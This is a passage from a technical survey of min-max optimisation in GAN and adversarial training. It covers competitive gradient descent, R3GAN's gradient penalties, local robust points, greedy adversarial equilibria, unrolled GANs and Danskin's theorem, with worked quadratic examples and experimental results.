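Farnia and Ozdaglar's frozen-discriminator test could rule out a Nash equilibrium but not a minimax point. Freezing the generator does test for a minimax point, because the discriminator cannot improve locally at any local minimax point. The MNIST discriminator could still improve a lot. Consistent with this, Berard and colleagues' curvature measurements put one CIFAR10 discriminator at a saddle of its own loss.

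But the test cannot distinguish a stable point from one where the discriminator has not yet caught up with the generator. If the generator was still improving at iteration 9,000, the discriminator's loss would have fallen in the same way. Schäfer and colleagues acknowledge that joint training would also have diverged after a long time, so the checkpoint was at most temporarily stable. The result also may not hold for other training methods. When Wang and colleagues trained a small GAN with Follow-the-Ridge, the second derivatives had the signs that a local minimax point requires.

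### Do discriminators learn visible flaws first?

Schäfer and colleagues hypothesize, but do not prove, that the more visible a flaw is, the faster a discriminator learns to detect it. The link from stability to image quality depends on this hypothesis. In the quadratic example, (0, 0) is stable only when the max player learns slowly. If discriminators also learn slowly when the remaining flaws are hard to see, simultaneous training will be most stable around generators whose images look right.

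In their one test of the hypothesis, they stopped GAN training on CIFAR-10 at different times to get generators of different quality, then trained a new discriminator against each one. The discriminators started from a network that could already classify the dataset's images, so that the early phase of learning did not distort the comparison. All the discriminators eventually reached near-perfect accuracy, but they improved more slowly against generators with higher Inception scores.

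This is what the hypothesis predicts, but it is weak support, because a generator stopped early is worse in every respect and almost any detector would catch it sooner. A decisive test would compare two generators with equally large errors, where people can see the errors of only one. The Inception score also comes from an image classifier, so the experiment shows only that two networks' outputs agree, and it involves no human viewers. There is some reason to expect people to judge differently, since image classifiers can change their answers completely after pixel changes that people hardly notice, which is the problem adversarial training is meant to fix. But this sensitivity in trained networks does not show what they learn first, which is what the hypothesis is about.

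A toy experiment shows how the mechanism would work if the hypothesis were true. The generator outputs two numbers whose product cannot exceed e, about 2.72, so it cannot reach the target of (2, 2) and has to compromise. When the discriminator saw both numbers at the same scale, the generator matched one and then the other in a cycle. Schäfer and colleagues then shrank the second number by a factor of 100 before showing it to the discriminator, to imitate a less visible feature. The generator now spent long periods near (2, 1.36), which is the best compromise if errors in the first number matter most, although the experimenters had not specified which number mattered more.

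Simultaneous gradient descent produced this effect in only 13 of 20 runs, even though the game had just 28 weights per player and was built to show it. The generator did not stay there permanently.

### Competitive gradient descent

If the threat of a counterattack is what holds a discriminator in place, an algorithm in which each player anticipates the other's next move should hold it more firmly. Schäfer and Anandkumar (2019), in *Competitive Gradient Descent*, had already proposed one. GDA treats the payoff as linear near the current point, which removes any interaction between the players. Competitive gradient descent also keeps the mixed second derivatives C. The players choose steps u and v to solve

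$$\min_u\; u^\top\nabla_x f + u^\top C v + \frac{\|u\|^2}{2\eta}, \qquad \max_v\; v^\top\nabla_y f + u^\top C v - \frac{\|v\|^2}{2\eta}$$

The best replies are u = −η(∇ₓf + Cv) and v = η(∇ᵧf + Cᵀu). Substituting one into the other gives the only Nash equilibrium of this local game, and the algorithm uses it as the update:

$$u = -\eta\,(I + \eta^2 CC^\top)^{-1}(\nabla_x f + \eta C\nabla_y f), \qquad v = \eta\,(I + \eta^2 C^\top C)^{-1}(\nabla_y f - \eta C^\top\nabla_x f)$$

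On xy, each step of competitive gradient descent divides the distance from (0, 0) by √(1 + η²), so larger steps converge faster. GDA multiplies the distance by the same factor. On x² + 10xy + y² with both step sizes at 0.1, competitive gradient descent multiplies the distance by about 0.69 per step in the long run, while GDA multiplies it by 1.4. With equal step sizes, competitive gradient descent always converges on this payoff and GDA never does. Competitive gradient descent also converges to the solution of −x² + xy when the step sizes are equal and above 2.

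Schäfer and Anandkumar designed the method to compute Nash equilibria, but it can converge to (0, 0), which is not a Nash equilibrium of x² + 10xy + y². Their local convergence theorem adds a term for the players' curvatures to a term that grows with the strength of the interaction, so a strong interaction can make the sum positive even where a player's curvature has the wrong sign.

Like Follow-the-Ridge, the method needs a matrix inverse at every step. But its matrix, I + η²CCᵀ, is always positive definite, so conjugate gradient applies directly and B does not need to be invertible.

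Kishan (2020), in *Reproducibility Challenge NeurIPS 2019 Report on "Competitive Gradient Descent"*, repeated the 2019 experiments and confirmed their results. On 6xy with a step size of 0.2, every method except competitive gradient descent diverged. On a GAN that had to learn a mixture of two Gaussians, competitive gradient descent found a reasonable approximation at all four step sizes, while the others cycled and then diverged. Kishan also reported that competitive gradient descent failed in one case, on 3xy with a step size of 0.2, from starting points on the line y = 5x/3. This is probably a fault in the code, because by the formula each step multiplies the distance to the origin by about 0.86 from any starting point.

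Schäfer and colleagues ran the algorithm on the tests described above. Over-training the MNIST discriminator with it produced a discriminator even harder to fool than the checkpoint. In the toy game with the target (2, 2), the compromise appeared in 17 of 20 runs instead of 13, and lasted longer.

Their main experiment, on CIFAR-10, compared Adam with a version of competitive gradient descent that, like Adam, gives each weight its own step size. They used a network that other researchers had designed for the Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty, and tried the original and Wasserstein payoffs with no regularisation, a penalty on the discriminator's weights, spectral normalisation or a gradient penalty. Competitive gradient descent on the Wasserstein payoff with no regularisation got the highest Inception score, about 10% above that of the gradient-penalty GAN trained with Adam. The FID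 results were consistent with this.

That result is striking because, without any limit on the discriminator, the Wasserstein payoff has an infinite worst case for almost every generator. No minimax argument can explain why training on it works, so the explanation must lie in the training process. The result is weaker evidence about which part of the process matters, because competitive gradient descent also damps rotation around ordinary Nash equilibria, such as that of xy, and this alone could explain the better score.

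The method was also considerably slower than Adam with spectral normalisation, measured by the number of gradients and second-derivative products each needed. It did not converge on the original GAN payoff with no regularisation or only a weak weight penalty, although its score was still higher than Adam's.

### Explicit penalties as a rival explanation

Schäfer and colleagues wrote that gradient penalties had only limited success in stabilising GANs. The best evidence against this claim is R3GAN, which Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) present in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* It gets its stability from two explicit gradient penalties on the discriminator. R1 is γ/2 times the average squared norm of the gradient of the discriminator's score with respect to the image, over real images, and R2 is the same quantity over generated images.

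The small Wasserstein GAN from an earlier section, with samples at x, a discriminator of slope y and payoff −xy, shows what such a penalty does. Without a penalty, GDA spirals away from the solution because the discriminator still has a slope when the generator is perfect, and this slope pushes the generator off again. With R1 the payoff becomes

$$-xy - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,y^2$$

and the discriminator now has a unique best response. With γ = 1 and both step sizes at 0.1, the distance to the solution shrinks by about 5% per step in the long run. The solution is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If the generator freezes at x = 0, the discriminator stays at y = 0, so this GAN would pass the test that the MNIST GAN failed.

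R3GAN also uses a relativistic loss, in which the discriminator scores each generated image against a real one. Under the ordinary loss, the generator can do well by moving all its samples just past a single boundary, no matter where they land on the other side, which encourages it to leave out some kinds of image. Huang and colleagues proved that training with the relativistic loss alone does not always converge, but that adding either R1 or R2 makes it converge if it starts close enough to a perfect generator.

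They then trained small networks on StackedMNIST, a dataset with 1,000 equally common kinds of image:

| Loss | Kinds of image found | Divergence from an even spread |
|---|---|---|
| Relativistic, R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Original, R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
| Relativistic, R1 only | training diverged | – |
| Original, R1 only | training diverged | – |

In the third row, relativistic training with R1 alone satisfies the local convergence theorem, yet it diverged early for every γ from 0.1 to 100. Huang and colleagues explain that training starts far from the solution, where a penalty on real images has little effect on the discriminator's behavior on generated images, and its gradients on those images explode.

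With a modern network design, R3GAN reached an FID (lower is better) of 1.96 on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.42 for a StyleGAN2 variant. On 256×256 photographs of faces, it scored 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. Most of the improvement came from the network design. In the step-by-step comparison on faces, replacing the loss lowered FID from 12.46 to 11.65, and changing the networks then lowered it to 7.05. Huang and colleagues credit the loss with making training stable enough to allow those network changes. They did not test the model at high resolution on ImageNet or on text-to-image generation.

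Other researchers have used the recipe. *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) uses it for a GAN baseline outside image generation, with penalties that shrink during training, and *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) uses it to synthesise images of embryos. *Gradient Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* describes an older method that limits the discriminator's slope everywhere by construction, and also reports better scores than earlier methods on the same networks.

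R3GAN undermines the claim that explicit penalties can't stabilise GANs, and its penalties use the pixel-based slopes that Schäfer and colleagues considered unsuitable. It does not settle where image quality comes from. A penalty on slopes contains no information about what a face looks like, and the generator may still get that information from the order in which the discriminator network learns. Running the frozen-generator test on R3GAN would help answer this. If its discriminator improved rapidly against a fixed generator, the penalties would not have removed the effect that Schäfer and colleagues describe.

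### Other side effects of simultaneous training

Simultaneous training may also affect how well a model performs on new data. In *Train simultaneously, generalize better*, Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) compared GDA with a method that fully solves the max player's problem before each step of the min player. They bounded the gap between a model's worst case on its training data and on the full distribution. For payoffs that are strongly concave in y but not convex in x, the bounds favour GDA if the two learning rates are similar. Their GAN experiments also favoured GDA.

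This supports the idea that a fully trained discriminator is a bad guide, though comparing two upper bounds does not prove that one method is better. The condition also differs from that of the quadratic example, where similar learning rates cause divergence. The bounds can be poor for simultaneous training too. Farnia and Ozdaglar show that GDA's gap can grow exponentially with the number of steps when the payoff is only convex in x and concave in y, as with xy.

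The finite size of training steps has an effect of its own. Ordinary gradient descent with step size h behaves approximately like continuous descent on the loss plus h/4 times its squared gradient, so it prefers flat regions. Rosca and Deisenroth (2023), in *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent*, extend this analysis to pairs of players with any two losses, building on earlier work on zero-sum games. When the losses are exact opposites and the step sizes are equal, the min player in effect descends

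$$f + \frac{h}{4}\|\nabla_x f\|^2 - \frac{h}{4}\|\nabla_y f\|^2$$

The last term rewards the min player for making the max player's gradient larger. On xy it equals −hx²/4, the same outward push that Grimmer and colleagues found. This side effect therefore works against the stability in the example of Schäfer and colleagues. That stability comes from the difference in speed and persists even for infinitely small steps. With the generator loss that GAN trainers normally use, the two losses are not opposites and the last term takes another form. Rosca and Deisenroth left measuring these effects in trained networks to others.

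### Local robust points

None of this defines a solution. Implicit competitive regularisation describes how training behaves, and whether a point is stable depends on the algorithm and the step sizes. Zhang and colleagues proposed a definition that depends only on the payoff and covers such points. At a local minimax point, only the min player guards against small moves by its opponent. At a local robust point, both players do. The min player's worst case is again φ_ε(x), the highest payoff the max player can reach within ε of y*. The max player's worst case is

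$$\psi_\varepsilon(y) = \min_{\|x - x^*\|\le\varepsilon} f(x, y)$$

The pair (x*, y*) is a local robust point if x* is a local minimum of φ_ε for some sequence of radii ε that shrinks to 0, and y* is a local maximum of ψ_ε for some such sequence, possibly a different one. Either sequence may also be all zeros, which means that the corresponding player knows its opponent's position. If the max player knows this, the local robust points are the local minimax points, and if the min player does, they are the local maximin points.

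For x² + 10xy + y² at (0, 0), the max player's best reply to any small x is at the edge of its range, so φ_ε(x) = x² + 10ε|x| + ε², which is lowest at x = 0. For small y, the min player's best reply is x = −5y, so ψ_ε(y) = −24y², which is highest at y = 0. Therefore (0, 0) is a local robust point.

Zhang and colleagues give a test for payoffs of the form ax²/2 + cxy + by²/2, where each player controls one number. If c is not 0, then (0, 0) is a local robust point exactly when c² ≥ ab. In the motion that GDA follows for very small steps, the product of the two eigenvalues is proportional to c² − ab. When c² < ab, one eigenvalue is therefore real and positive, and the pair moves away from (0, 0) along a straight line whatever the step sizes. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, when c² ≠ ab, every stable point of GDA, GDA with momentum, extragradient and optimistic GDA in these games is a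 local robust point.

| Payoff | c² | ab | What (0, 0) is | Can GDA settle there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −x² + 4xy − y² | 16 | 4 | minimax point | if the max player is faster |
| x² + 10xy + y² | 100 | 4 | maximin point | if the min player is faster |
| −x² + xy + y² | 1 | −4 | local robust point only | never |
| x² + xy + y² | 1 | 4 | not a solution | never |

The definition is permissive enough to admit the origin for the payoff −x² + xy + y², where both players are at their worst choices. With y fixed at 0 the payoff is −x², and with x fixed at 0 it is y². The origin qualifies because each player's choice is evaluated against the worst small move by the other. If the max player may be anywhere within ε of 0, the min player's worst case is −x² + ε|x| + ε², which has a local minimum at x = 0. The origin still qualifies if the interaction term is only 0.001xy, although the min player can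 then lower its worst case by moving more than 0.001ε.

Extragradient never converges to this point, but a version of optimistic GDA can. Zhang and colleagues proved that in one-dimensional quadratic games, this version can reach any local robust point with c² ≠ ab, given the right settings. It moves each player along k times its current gradient minus its previous gradient. For −x² + xy + y² with equal step sizes, it converges only if k is just above 1 and the step sizes are between 0.40 and 0.45. A trainer who wanted a good generator would count convergence to this point as a failure of the algorithm.

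The match between the definition and the algorithm ends when each player controls two numbers. Consider

$$f = -x_1^2 + x_1y_1 + x_2y_2 + y_2^2$$

which is the sum of two separate games. The first, −x₁² + x₁y₁, has a minimax solution at the origin, and optimistic GDA reaches it only if the max player's step is above 1 and the min player's is below 1. The second is its mirror image and has a maximin solution that requires the opposite. A single step size per player can't satisfy both, so optimistic GDA never reaches the origin, although it is a local robust point. Zhang and colleagues proved that GDA, with or without momentum, and extragradient can't reach it either, and they suggest that separate step sizes for each weight, as in Adam, may be necessary. But competitive gradient descent, which their proof does not cover, reaches the origin with one step size for both players, provided it is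 above 2.

When each player controls one number, any point that attracts GDA solves the game in at least one order of play, as long as c² ≠ ab. Jin and colleagues showed that when each player controls two numbers, GDA can converge to a point that solves the game in neither order. Zhang and colleagues note that the point in this example is a local robust point. The example is the best argument for that concept, because no definition with a leader and a follower covers the point.

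A further difficulty is that membership depends on how one measures the size of a move. Zhang and colleagues give the payoff

$$f = -x_2^2 + x_1y_1 + x_2y_2 + y_1^2$$

at the origin. If the max player can change y₁ and y₂ by up to ε each, so that its range is a square, it goes to the edge in y₁ to collect y₁² and still has all of y₂ available to answer a move in x₂. The origin is then a local robust point. If its range is a disc of radius ε, going to the edge in y₁ uses up the whole range. Any response in y₂ costs it some of y₁², and the min player gains by moving x₂, so the origin does not qualify. Local minimax points don't have this problem, because their max player starts at the best point in its neighbourhood.

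For general quadratic games, Zhang and colleagues choose a box aligned with the directions of curvature and derive an exact test. The test exempts any move by one player that changes the other player's slope in a direction where the other player's own curvature is zero or has the wrong sign. In the example made of two separate games, it exempts every move, so the origin passes automatically. It may also exempt a large share of moves in networks with many flat directions, in which case passing would reveal little about a trained GAN.

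## Solutions against an opponent with limited search

In practice, the max player is an algorithm that takes a limited number of steps, perhaps a few gradient steps for a discriminator and ten or forty for an attack. It does not find the best response that a global minimax point assumes, but it can leave the tiny neighbourhood that a local minimax point assumes. Some researchers have therefore included the max player's search procedure in the definition of a solution, so that the min player minimises the payoff this procedure would reach.

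### A follower that only climbs

Suppose that, for some choice x, the payoff as a function of y has a peak of height 1 at y = 0, a dip to 0.5 at y = 1 and a peak of height 2 at y = 2. Under global minimax, x scores 2. But a follower that starts at y = 0 and only moves uphill never crosses the dip, so x scores 1 against that follower. If another choice x′ gives the payoff a single peak of height 1.5, a global minimax leader prefers x′, while a leader facing the climbing follower prefers x.

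Mangoubi and Vishnoi (2020), in *Greedy Adversarial Equilibrium*, turned this follower into a definition. A greedy path is a continuous path in y along which, at every point, the payoff either rises at a rate above a tolerance ε or has a second derivative above √(ρε), where ρ bounds how quickly the second derivatives of f can change. The second option lets the follower leave the bottom of a dip, where the slope is zero. The greedy version of the worst-case function is

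$$g_\varepsilon(x, y) = \sup\{f(x, z) : \text{a greedy path leads from } y \text{ to } z\}$$

The score of x depends on where the follower starts. In the example, x scores 1 if the follower starts at y = 0 and 2 if it starts at y = 2. The score is also 2 if the follower starts at the bottom of the dip, because it can climb either way from there and the definition takes the higher peak.

A pair (x*, y*) is a greedy adversarial equilibrium if y* is approximately a local maximum of f(x*, y) and x* is approximately a local minimum of g_ε(x, y*). The follower may move any distance, whereas in Jin and colleagues' definition it must stay within a radius that shrinks to zero.

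The second condition has to account for jumps in g_ε. Mangoubi and Vishnoi give an example with payoff cos(x + y)·sin(2x + 2y) − e^(−x²). Where x + y lies between about −2.52 and −0.62, the follower climbs to a peak where the first term is 0. Just outside that range, it climbs to a peak where the first term is 0.77, so a tiny change in x can raise the leader's score by 0.77. They therefore cap g_ε at its value at x*, average the capped function over random shifts of x with standard deviation σ, and require the result to have almost no slope and almost no downward curvature at x*. They use the cap because averaging alone can move a minimum that lies next to a jump.

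### Why a greedy equilibrium always exists

Mangoubi and Vishnoi proved that every bounded payoff has such a point if its second derivatives change at a limited rate and both players can choose any numbers. Their proof is an algorithm:

1. The follower climbs from its current y to a peak.
2. The leader tries random changes to x. For each one, the follower climbs again from the same y, and the leader keeps the change only if the new peak is lower than the old one by at least some amount γ.
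3. The follower moves to the new peak, and the search for a better x starts again.

Every change the leader keeps lowers the height of the peak by at least γ. Moving the follower to that peak in step 3 doesn't raise the height again, because a follower that starts at a peak stays there. If the payoff lies between −b and b, the leader can therefore keep at most 2b/γ changes. GDA can cycle because it has no such measure of progress.

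In the running example, −x² + 4xy − y², the follower's peak is at y = 2x and has height 3x². From x = 1 the leader rejects a move to 1.2, because the height would rise from 3 to 4.32, and accepts a move to 0.8, where it is 1.92. (This payoff is unbounded, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but the procedure still works.)

The follower's ascent finds one greedy path, which may not be the best, so the value it reaches is a lower bound on g_ε. The two are equal at a peak, so a point x* that locally minimises the lower bound also locally minimises g_ε.

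The algorithm succeeds with probability at least 9/10 from any starting point, and the number of evaluations of f and its derivatives is polynomial in the number of variables, 1/ε, 1/σ, b and ρ. Mangoubi and Vishnoi did not try to make the polynomial small, and the method uses the follower's second derivatives, so the result is more a proof of feasibility than a training method.

The theorem covers some payoffs for which other solution concepts have no solution. For example, sin(x + y) has no Nash equilibrium, but every peak is a greedy equilibrium because the follower can bring the payoff back to 1 after any small move by the leader. The payoff y² − 2xy on a square has no local minimax point. Mangoubi and Vishnoi extend it to the whole plane by reflecting it at the edges of the square and smoothing the result. The extended payoff still has no local minimax point, but it has a greedy equilibrium.

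Existence is easier to guarantee partly because a greedy equilibrium need not be stationary. In the earlier example, −y⁴/4 + y²/2 − xy, suppose the follower is on its peak at y = 1 and the leader is at the global minimax choice, x = 0. Raising x lowers this peak from 0.25 to about −0.08 at x = 0.385, where the peak vanishes and the follower climbs to the other peak, with a value of about 0.67. The leader's best choice against the greedy follower is therefore just below 0.385. The slope in x there is about −0.58, so GDA would increase x past 0.385, while the greedy algorithm rejects that step. The exponential lower bound of Bernasconi and colleagues concerns approximately stationary points, so it does not apply to greedy equilibria.

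But this is a bad place for the leader to stop, because a follower that could find the higher peak would get 0.67 there, compared with 0.25 at x = 0.

### A first-order version for GANs

*A Convergent and Dimension-Independent First-Order Algorithm for Min-Max Optimization* (Keswani, Mangoubi and colleagues, 2021) drops the second derivatives. The follower runs gradient ascent until its gradient is small, and the leader draws proposed changes from a distribution that the trainer chooses. The algorithm stops after rejecting many proposals in a row. At that point, with high probability, a random proposal has at most a small chance ω of lowering the leader's score by more than δ. The number of gradient evaluations doesn't depend on the number of variables.

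That independence comes largely from the definition, which becomes easier for the leader to satisfy as the number of variables grows. Suppose the leader minimizes its squared distance from the solution, x has 10,000 variables, and each proposal adds standard normal noise to all of them. The noise alone then adds about 10,000 to the squared distance. A leader 10 units from the solution will practically never draw an improvement, so its position counts as an equilibrium. For GANs, Keswani and colleagues instead use steps along the generator's own noisy gradient as proposals. This makes the test more meaningful, but it checks only that direction. Mangoubi and Vishnoi also point out that the first-order version admits points where both players are at a local minimum, such as (0, 0) in x² + y², because a follower with zero slope doesn't move.

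Keswani and colleagues tested the method on a GAN that had to learn four well-separated clusters of points in the plane. They ran each method 20 times for 1,500 iterations and counted how many clusters the generator reproduced. The baselines included optimistic mirror descent, a relative of optimistic GDA, and unrolled GANs with six unrolling steps.

| Runs (out of 20) that learned | 1 cluster | 2 | 3 | all 4 |
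|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy method, 6 discriminator steps | 0 | 3 | 3 | 14 |
| GDA, 1 discriminator step | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GDA, 6 discriminator steps | 1 | 15 | 0 | 4 |
| Optimistic mirror descent | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrolled GAN | 15 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The most informative comparison is with GDA at six discriminator steps, because the greedy method also takes six. The rule for accepting generator steps therefore probably accounts for most of the difference between 14 runs and 4. The trained version is looser than the one in the theorem, because it takes a fixed number of discriminator steps whether or not the slope has become small, and it accepts one in four of the steps that raise the loss. The task is also tiny, and the image results are preliminary.

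### Unrolled GANs

Unrolled GANs perform poorly in that table, which conflicts with the original results. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained a GAN on eight clusters arranged in a circle. With ordinary training, the generator moved from one cluster to the next without ever covering them all. With ten unrolling steps, it spread out and converged to the data. The two experiments differ in the number of unrolling steps, the networks and the length of training, so neither shows how well the method works in general.

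In an unrolled GAN, the generator minimises

$$f_K(x, y) = f\big(x, y_K(x, y)\big)$$

where y_K is the result of K simulated ascent steps starting from the current discriminator y. With K = 0 this is ordinary training, and as K grows it approaches the payoff at a local best response. The slope of f_K in x has two parts:

$$\frac{df_K}{dx} = \nabla_x f(x, y_K) + \Big(\frac{dy_K}{dx}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_y f(x, y_K)$$

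Training with K discriminator steps per generator step uses only the first part of the generator's gradient. Metz and colleagues argue that leaving out the second part, which accounts for how the discriminator's steps would change if the generator changed, encourages mode collapse. The best generator against a fixed discriminator produces only the sample that scores highest, so each ordinary step moves the generator towards that sample. With the second part, the gradient also reflects that the discriminator would soon give that sample a low score.

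Metz and colleagues tested unrolling on images made by stacking three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. With a discriminator a quarter of the generator's size, the generator produced about 31 combinations without unrolling, 65 with one step, 236 with five and 327 with ten. With a discriminator half the generator's size, the figures were 628, 524, 732 and 817, so one step did worse than none. Networks of reasonable size produced all 1,000 without unrolling, so the method may help most when the discriminator is weak. The computation per generator step grows in proportion to K, the number of unrolling steps.

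In an unrolled GAN, the generator's objective changes from step to step because the discriminator y keeps learning alongside the generator x. The method has no general guarantee of convergence.

### Smooth algorithmic adversaries

Fiez, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, removed this difficulty by making the follower start afresh every time. The follower is a fixed procedure 𝒜, for instance T steps of gradient ascent from a random starting point that doesn't depend on x. The leader then solves an ordinary minimisation problem,

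$$\min_x\; f\big(x, \mathcal{A}(x)\big)$$

averaged over the procedure's random choices.

In the running example, suppose the follower starts at y = 0 and takes one step of size 0.1. It reaches y = 0.4x, and the payoff is 0.44x², which is lowest at x = 0, so one step is enough to recover the minimax solution. With steps of size 0.01, the follower needs eight steps to recover it. With seven or fewer, the leader can lower the payoff without limit by moving x away from 0.

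The leader also has to differentiate through the follower's step. At x = 1 the follower reaches y = 0.4. With y held fixed there, the slope in x is −2 + 1.6 = −0.4, so a descent step moves the leader away from the solution. Differentiating through the follower's step gives the slope of 0.44x² instead, which is 0.88 at x = 1, so a descent step moves the leader back toward the solution.

The follower may also run several procedures, or one procedure from several starting points, and keep the best result. In the two-peak example, suppose a start between −1 and 1 leads to the lower peak and a start between 1 and 3 leads to the higher one. With one random start between −1 and 3, x scores 1.5 on average, the same as x′. With the best of five random starts, x scores about 1.97 on average, so the leader prefers x′.

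Fiez and colleagues proved that stochastic gradient descent on this objective finds an approximately stationary point with a number of gradient evaluations proportional to 1/ε⁴. When the follower's procedure is deterministic, they give a second algorithm in which the leader repeatedly minimises its score plus a penalty for moving far. It needs about 1/ε³ evaluations, or about 1/ε² in one version. Progress is monotonic or nearly so, so neither algorithm can cycle. Both results require 𝒜 to be smooth, meaning that its output and its derivative change at a limited rate as x changes.

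Gradient ascent is smooth in this sense, but for general payoffs the bound on how quickly the derivative changes grows like (1 + ηL)^(2T), where η is the follower's step size, T is the number of steps, and L bounds how quickly the gradient of f changes. With ηL = 0.1, this factor is about 7 for 10 steps and about 2,000 for 40. The bound grows because a small change in x can put the same starting point on the other side of a dip, and the two paths end further apart the longer the follower climbs. In the limit the score jumps, as it does for the greedy follower. Fiez and colleagues think growth this fast is rare in practice, and in an experiment on handwritten digits the gradients did not grow exponentially with T.

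They also tested the method on the small GAN from earlier sections, with samples at x and a discriminator of slope y, but with the original GAN loss. GDA fails to converge here too. A discriminator that restarts near 0 and takes ten steps of size 0.01 ends, on average, at a slope of about 0.05x, which always pushes the generator towards 0. The generator converged even without differentiating through the discriminator's steps, but more slowly, because for small x the gradient that includes those steps is about twice as large. On a ring of eight clusters, with a new discriminator trained for 15 steps each time, the generator found every cluster in all ten runs.

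The main obstacle to using this method for images is that it restarts the discriminator. A network with 32 units can learn to separate clusters in the plane within 15 steps, but a discriminator for photographs probably can't learn anything useful from scratch in so few. Ordinary GAN training avoids this problem by carrying over the discriminator's weights.

Adversarial training fits the framework better because it already restarts its attack for every batch. But the usual attack projects each change back into the allowed set, and Fiez and colleagues show that procedures with projection can fail to be smooth. In their experiment, which left out the projection, differentiating through the attack gave better accuracy against several attacks than the usual training rule.

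### What such a solution promises

For any follower, the score f(x, 𝒜(x)) is at most the worst-case payoff φ(x). A low score therefore shows that the leader does well against that follower, but a stronger one could get more, up to φ(x). The leader can also lower its score without lowering the worst case, by making the follower's search fail, as it did at x = 0.385.

Mangoubi and Vishnoi note that a greedy equilibrium remains one if the follower gains access to other methods that stop at local maxima, such as gradient ascent with noise. At x* the follower is already at a peak, so these methods can raise the leader's score only at other choices of x, which gives the leader no new reason to move. The guarantee can fail if the follower uses simulated annealing, which sometimes steps downhill and so can cross a dip. In the two-peak example, annealing raises the score of x from 1 towards 2, and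 the leader would do better with x′.

The opponent's limited search matters less for GANs than for adversarial training. People use a trained generator without its discriminator, so a weak discriminator does harm only if it lets bad samples pass. A classifier, however, faces attackers who choose their own search methods. The next section covers the effects of training with a weak attack.

*On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games* (2024) calls for solution concepts that are meaningful, always exist and can be computed efficiently. The greedy equilibrium meets the last two requirements for bounded smooth payoffs but is weaker on the first. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) describes first-order Nash equilibria, where neither player can make a first-order gain, as perhaps the most natural concept that always exists. However,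 Bernasconi and colleagues' bound rules out finding them efficiently in general.

Hu and Simchi-Levi's algorithm also compares payoffs, but it tests random moves by the follower, whereas the greedy method of Keswani and colleagues tests moves by the leader. Hu and Simchi-Levi's guarantee covers true local minimax points but does not bound the running time. The greedy method's running time is bounded, but the method may stop at a point that a better search by the follower would rule out.

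## Adversarial training with an approximate attack

A classifier that does well against the short attack used in training may still fail against attackers who search for longer or in a different way. Training can go wrong in the weight update, the attack, or the loss that the attack is meant to raise.

### The attack and the weight update

Mądry and colleagues run a projected gradient attack before every weight update. With seven attack steps, each update takes about eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

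The attack climbs a loss with many peaks and can stop at a low one. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues attacked five images from each dataset, using 100,000 random starting points per image. The peaks they found were far apart, and the changes to the image that led to them were nearly orthogonal, but the loss at the peaks was similar, with no outliers. They conjectured that gradient-based attacks would not find much higher peaks, but acknowledged that a few isolated ones could exist.

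The conjecture held only roughly in their own tests. The network trained on handwritten digits classified 93.2% correctly under a 40-step attack from one starting point, and 89.3% under 100-step attacks from 20 starting points. On CIFAR10, accuracy was 50.0% against a 7-step attack and 45.8% against a 20-step attack.

### Danskin's theorem and descent directions

Danskin's theorem, from 1966, is the reason to expect that a weight update at the attacked images lowers the worst-case loss. Suppose that y ranges over a closed and bounded set, and that f and its gradient in x are continuous. Let Y*(x) be the set of best responses to x. If x moves in a direction h, the worst-case function φ changes at the rate

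$$\phi'(x; h) = \max_{y \in Y^*(x)} h^\top \nabla_x f(x, y)$$

If there is only one best response, φ has the same slope in x as f at that response. If there are several, φ changes at the rate of the one whose payoff rises fastest as x moves, so a step lowers φ only if it lowers the payoff at all of them.

Mądry and colleagues stated a corollary that stepping against the gradient at any single best response lowers φ, provided that the gradient isn't zero. Their proof shows only that φ rises when x moves along the gradient. With several best responses, φ can rise in both directions, so it doesn't follow that φ falls when x moves the other way.

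The payoff xy with y between −1 and 1 is a counterexample. Its worst case is |x|, and at x = 0 every y is a best response. If the attack returns y = 1, the slope in x is 1, so a step of size 0.1 moves x to −0.1 and raises the worst case from 0 to 0.1. Since x = 0 was already the best choice, no other step would have helped either. With two weights, a single attack can point the wrong way even where improvement is possible. Take

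$$f(x, y) = x_1 + 3x_2y, \qquad \phi(x) = x_1 + 3|x_2|$$

with y again between −1 and 1. At (0, 0) the attack y = 1 has gradient (1, 3), and a step of size η moves the weights to (−η, −3η), where the worst case is 8η. However small the step, the worst case rises. The attacks y = 1 and y = −1 together reveal a better direction. The average of their gradients is (1, 0), and a step against it lowers the worst case by η.

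Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, identified the error and built a method, Danskin's Descent Direction, on the correct reading of the theorem. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), the method collects a finite set of attacks on the same data and searches for the weighted average of their gradients that gives the steepest descent. On CIFAR10, networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a layer that rescales a network's internal signals) gained robustness faster in early training and trained more stably than with a single attack. But networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, the usual design, still did better with the standard method. Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain this.

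Exact ties are probably rare in a network, but near ties may be common. Cevher, in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, shows that attacks on one image from different starting points end at clearly separate points with similar losses, which agrees with the measurements of Mądry and colleagues. A near tie acts much like an exact one when the training step is long enough to move the weights past it.

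Even so, Cevher (2023) remarks in the lecture course *Mathematics of Data* that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice. The two-weight example suggests one reason. After the bad step from (0, 0) with η = 0.1, the weights are at (−0.1, −0.3) and the worst case is 0.8. The best attack is now y = −1, with gradient (1, −3), so the next step leads to (−0.2, 0), where the worst case is −0.2. Two averaged steps would have ended at the same point. Because the attack is recomputed after every update, the next step can correct a bad one.

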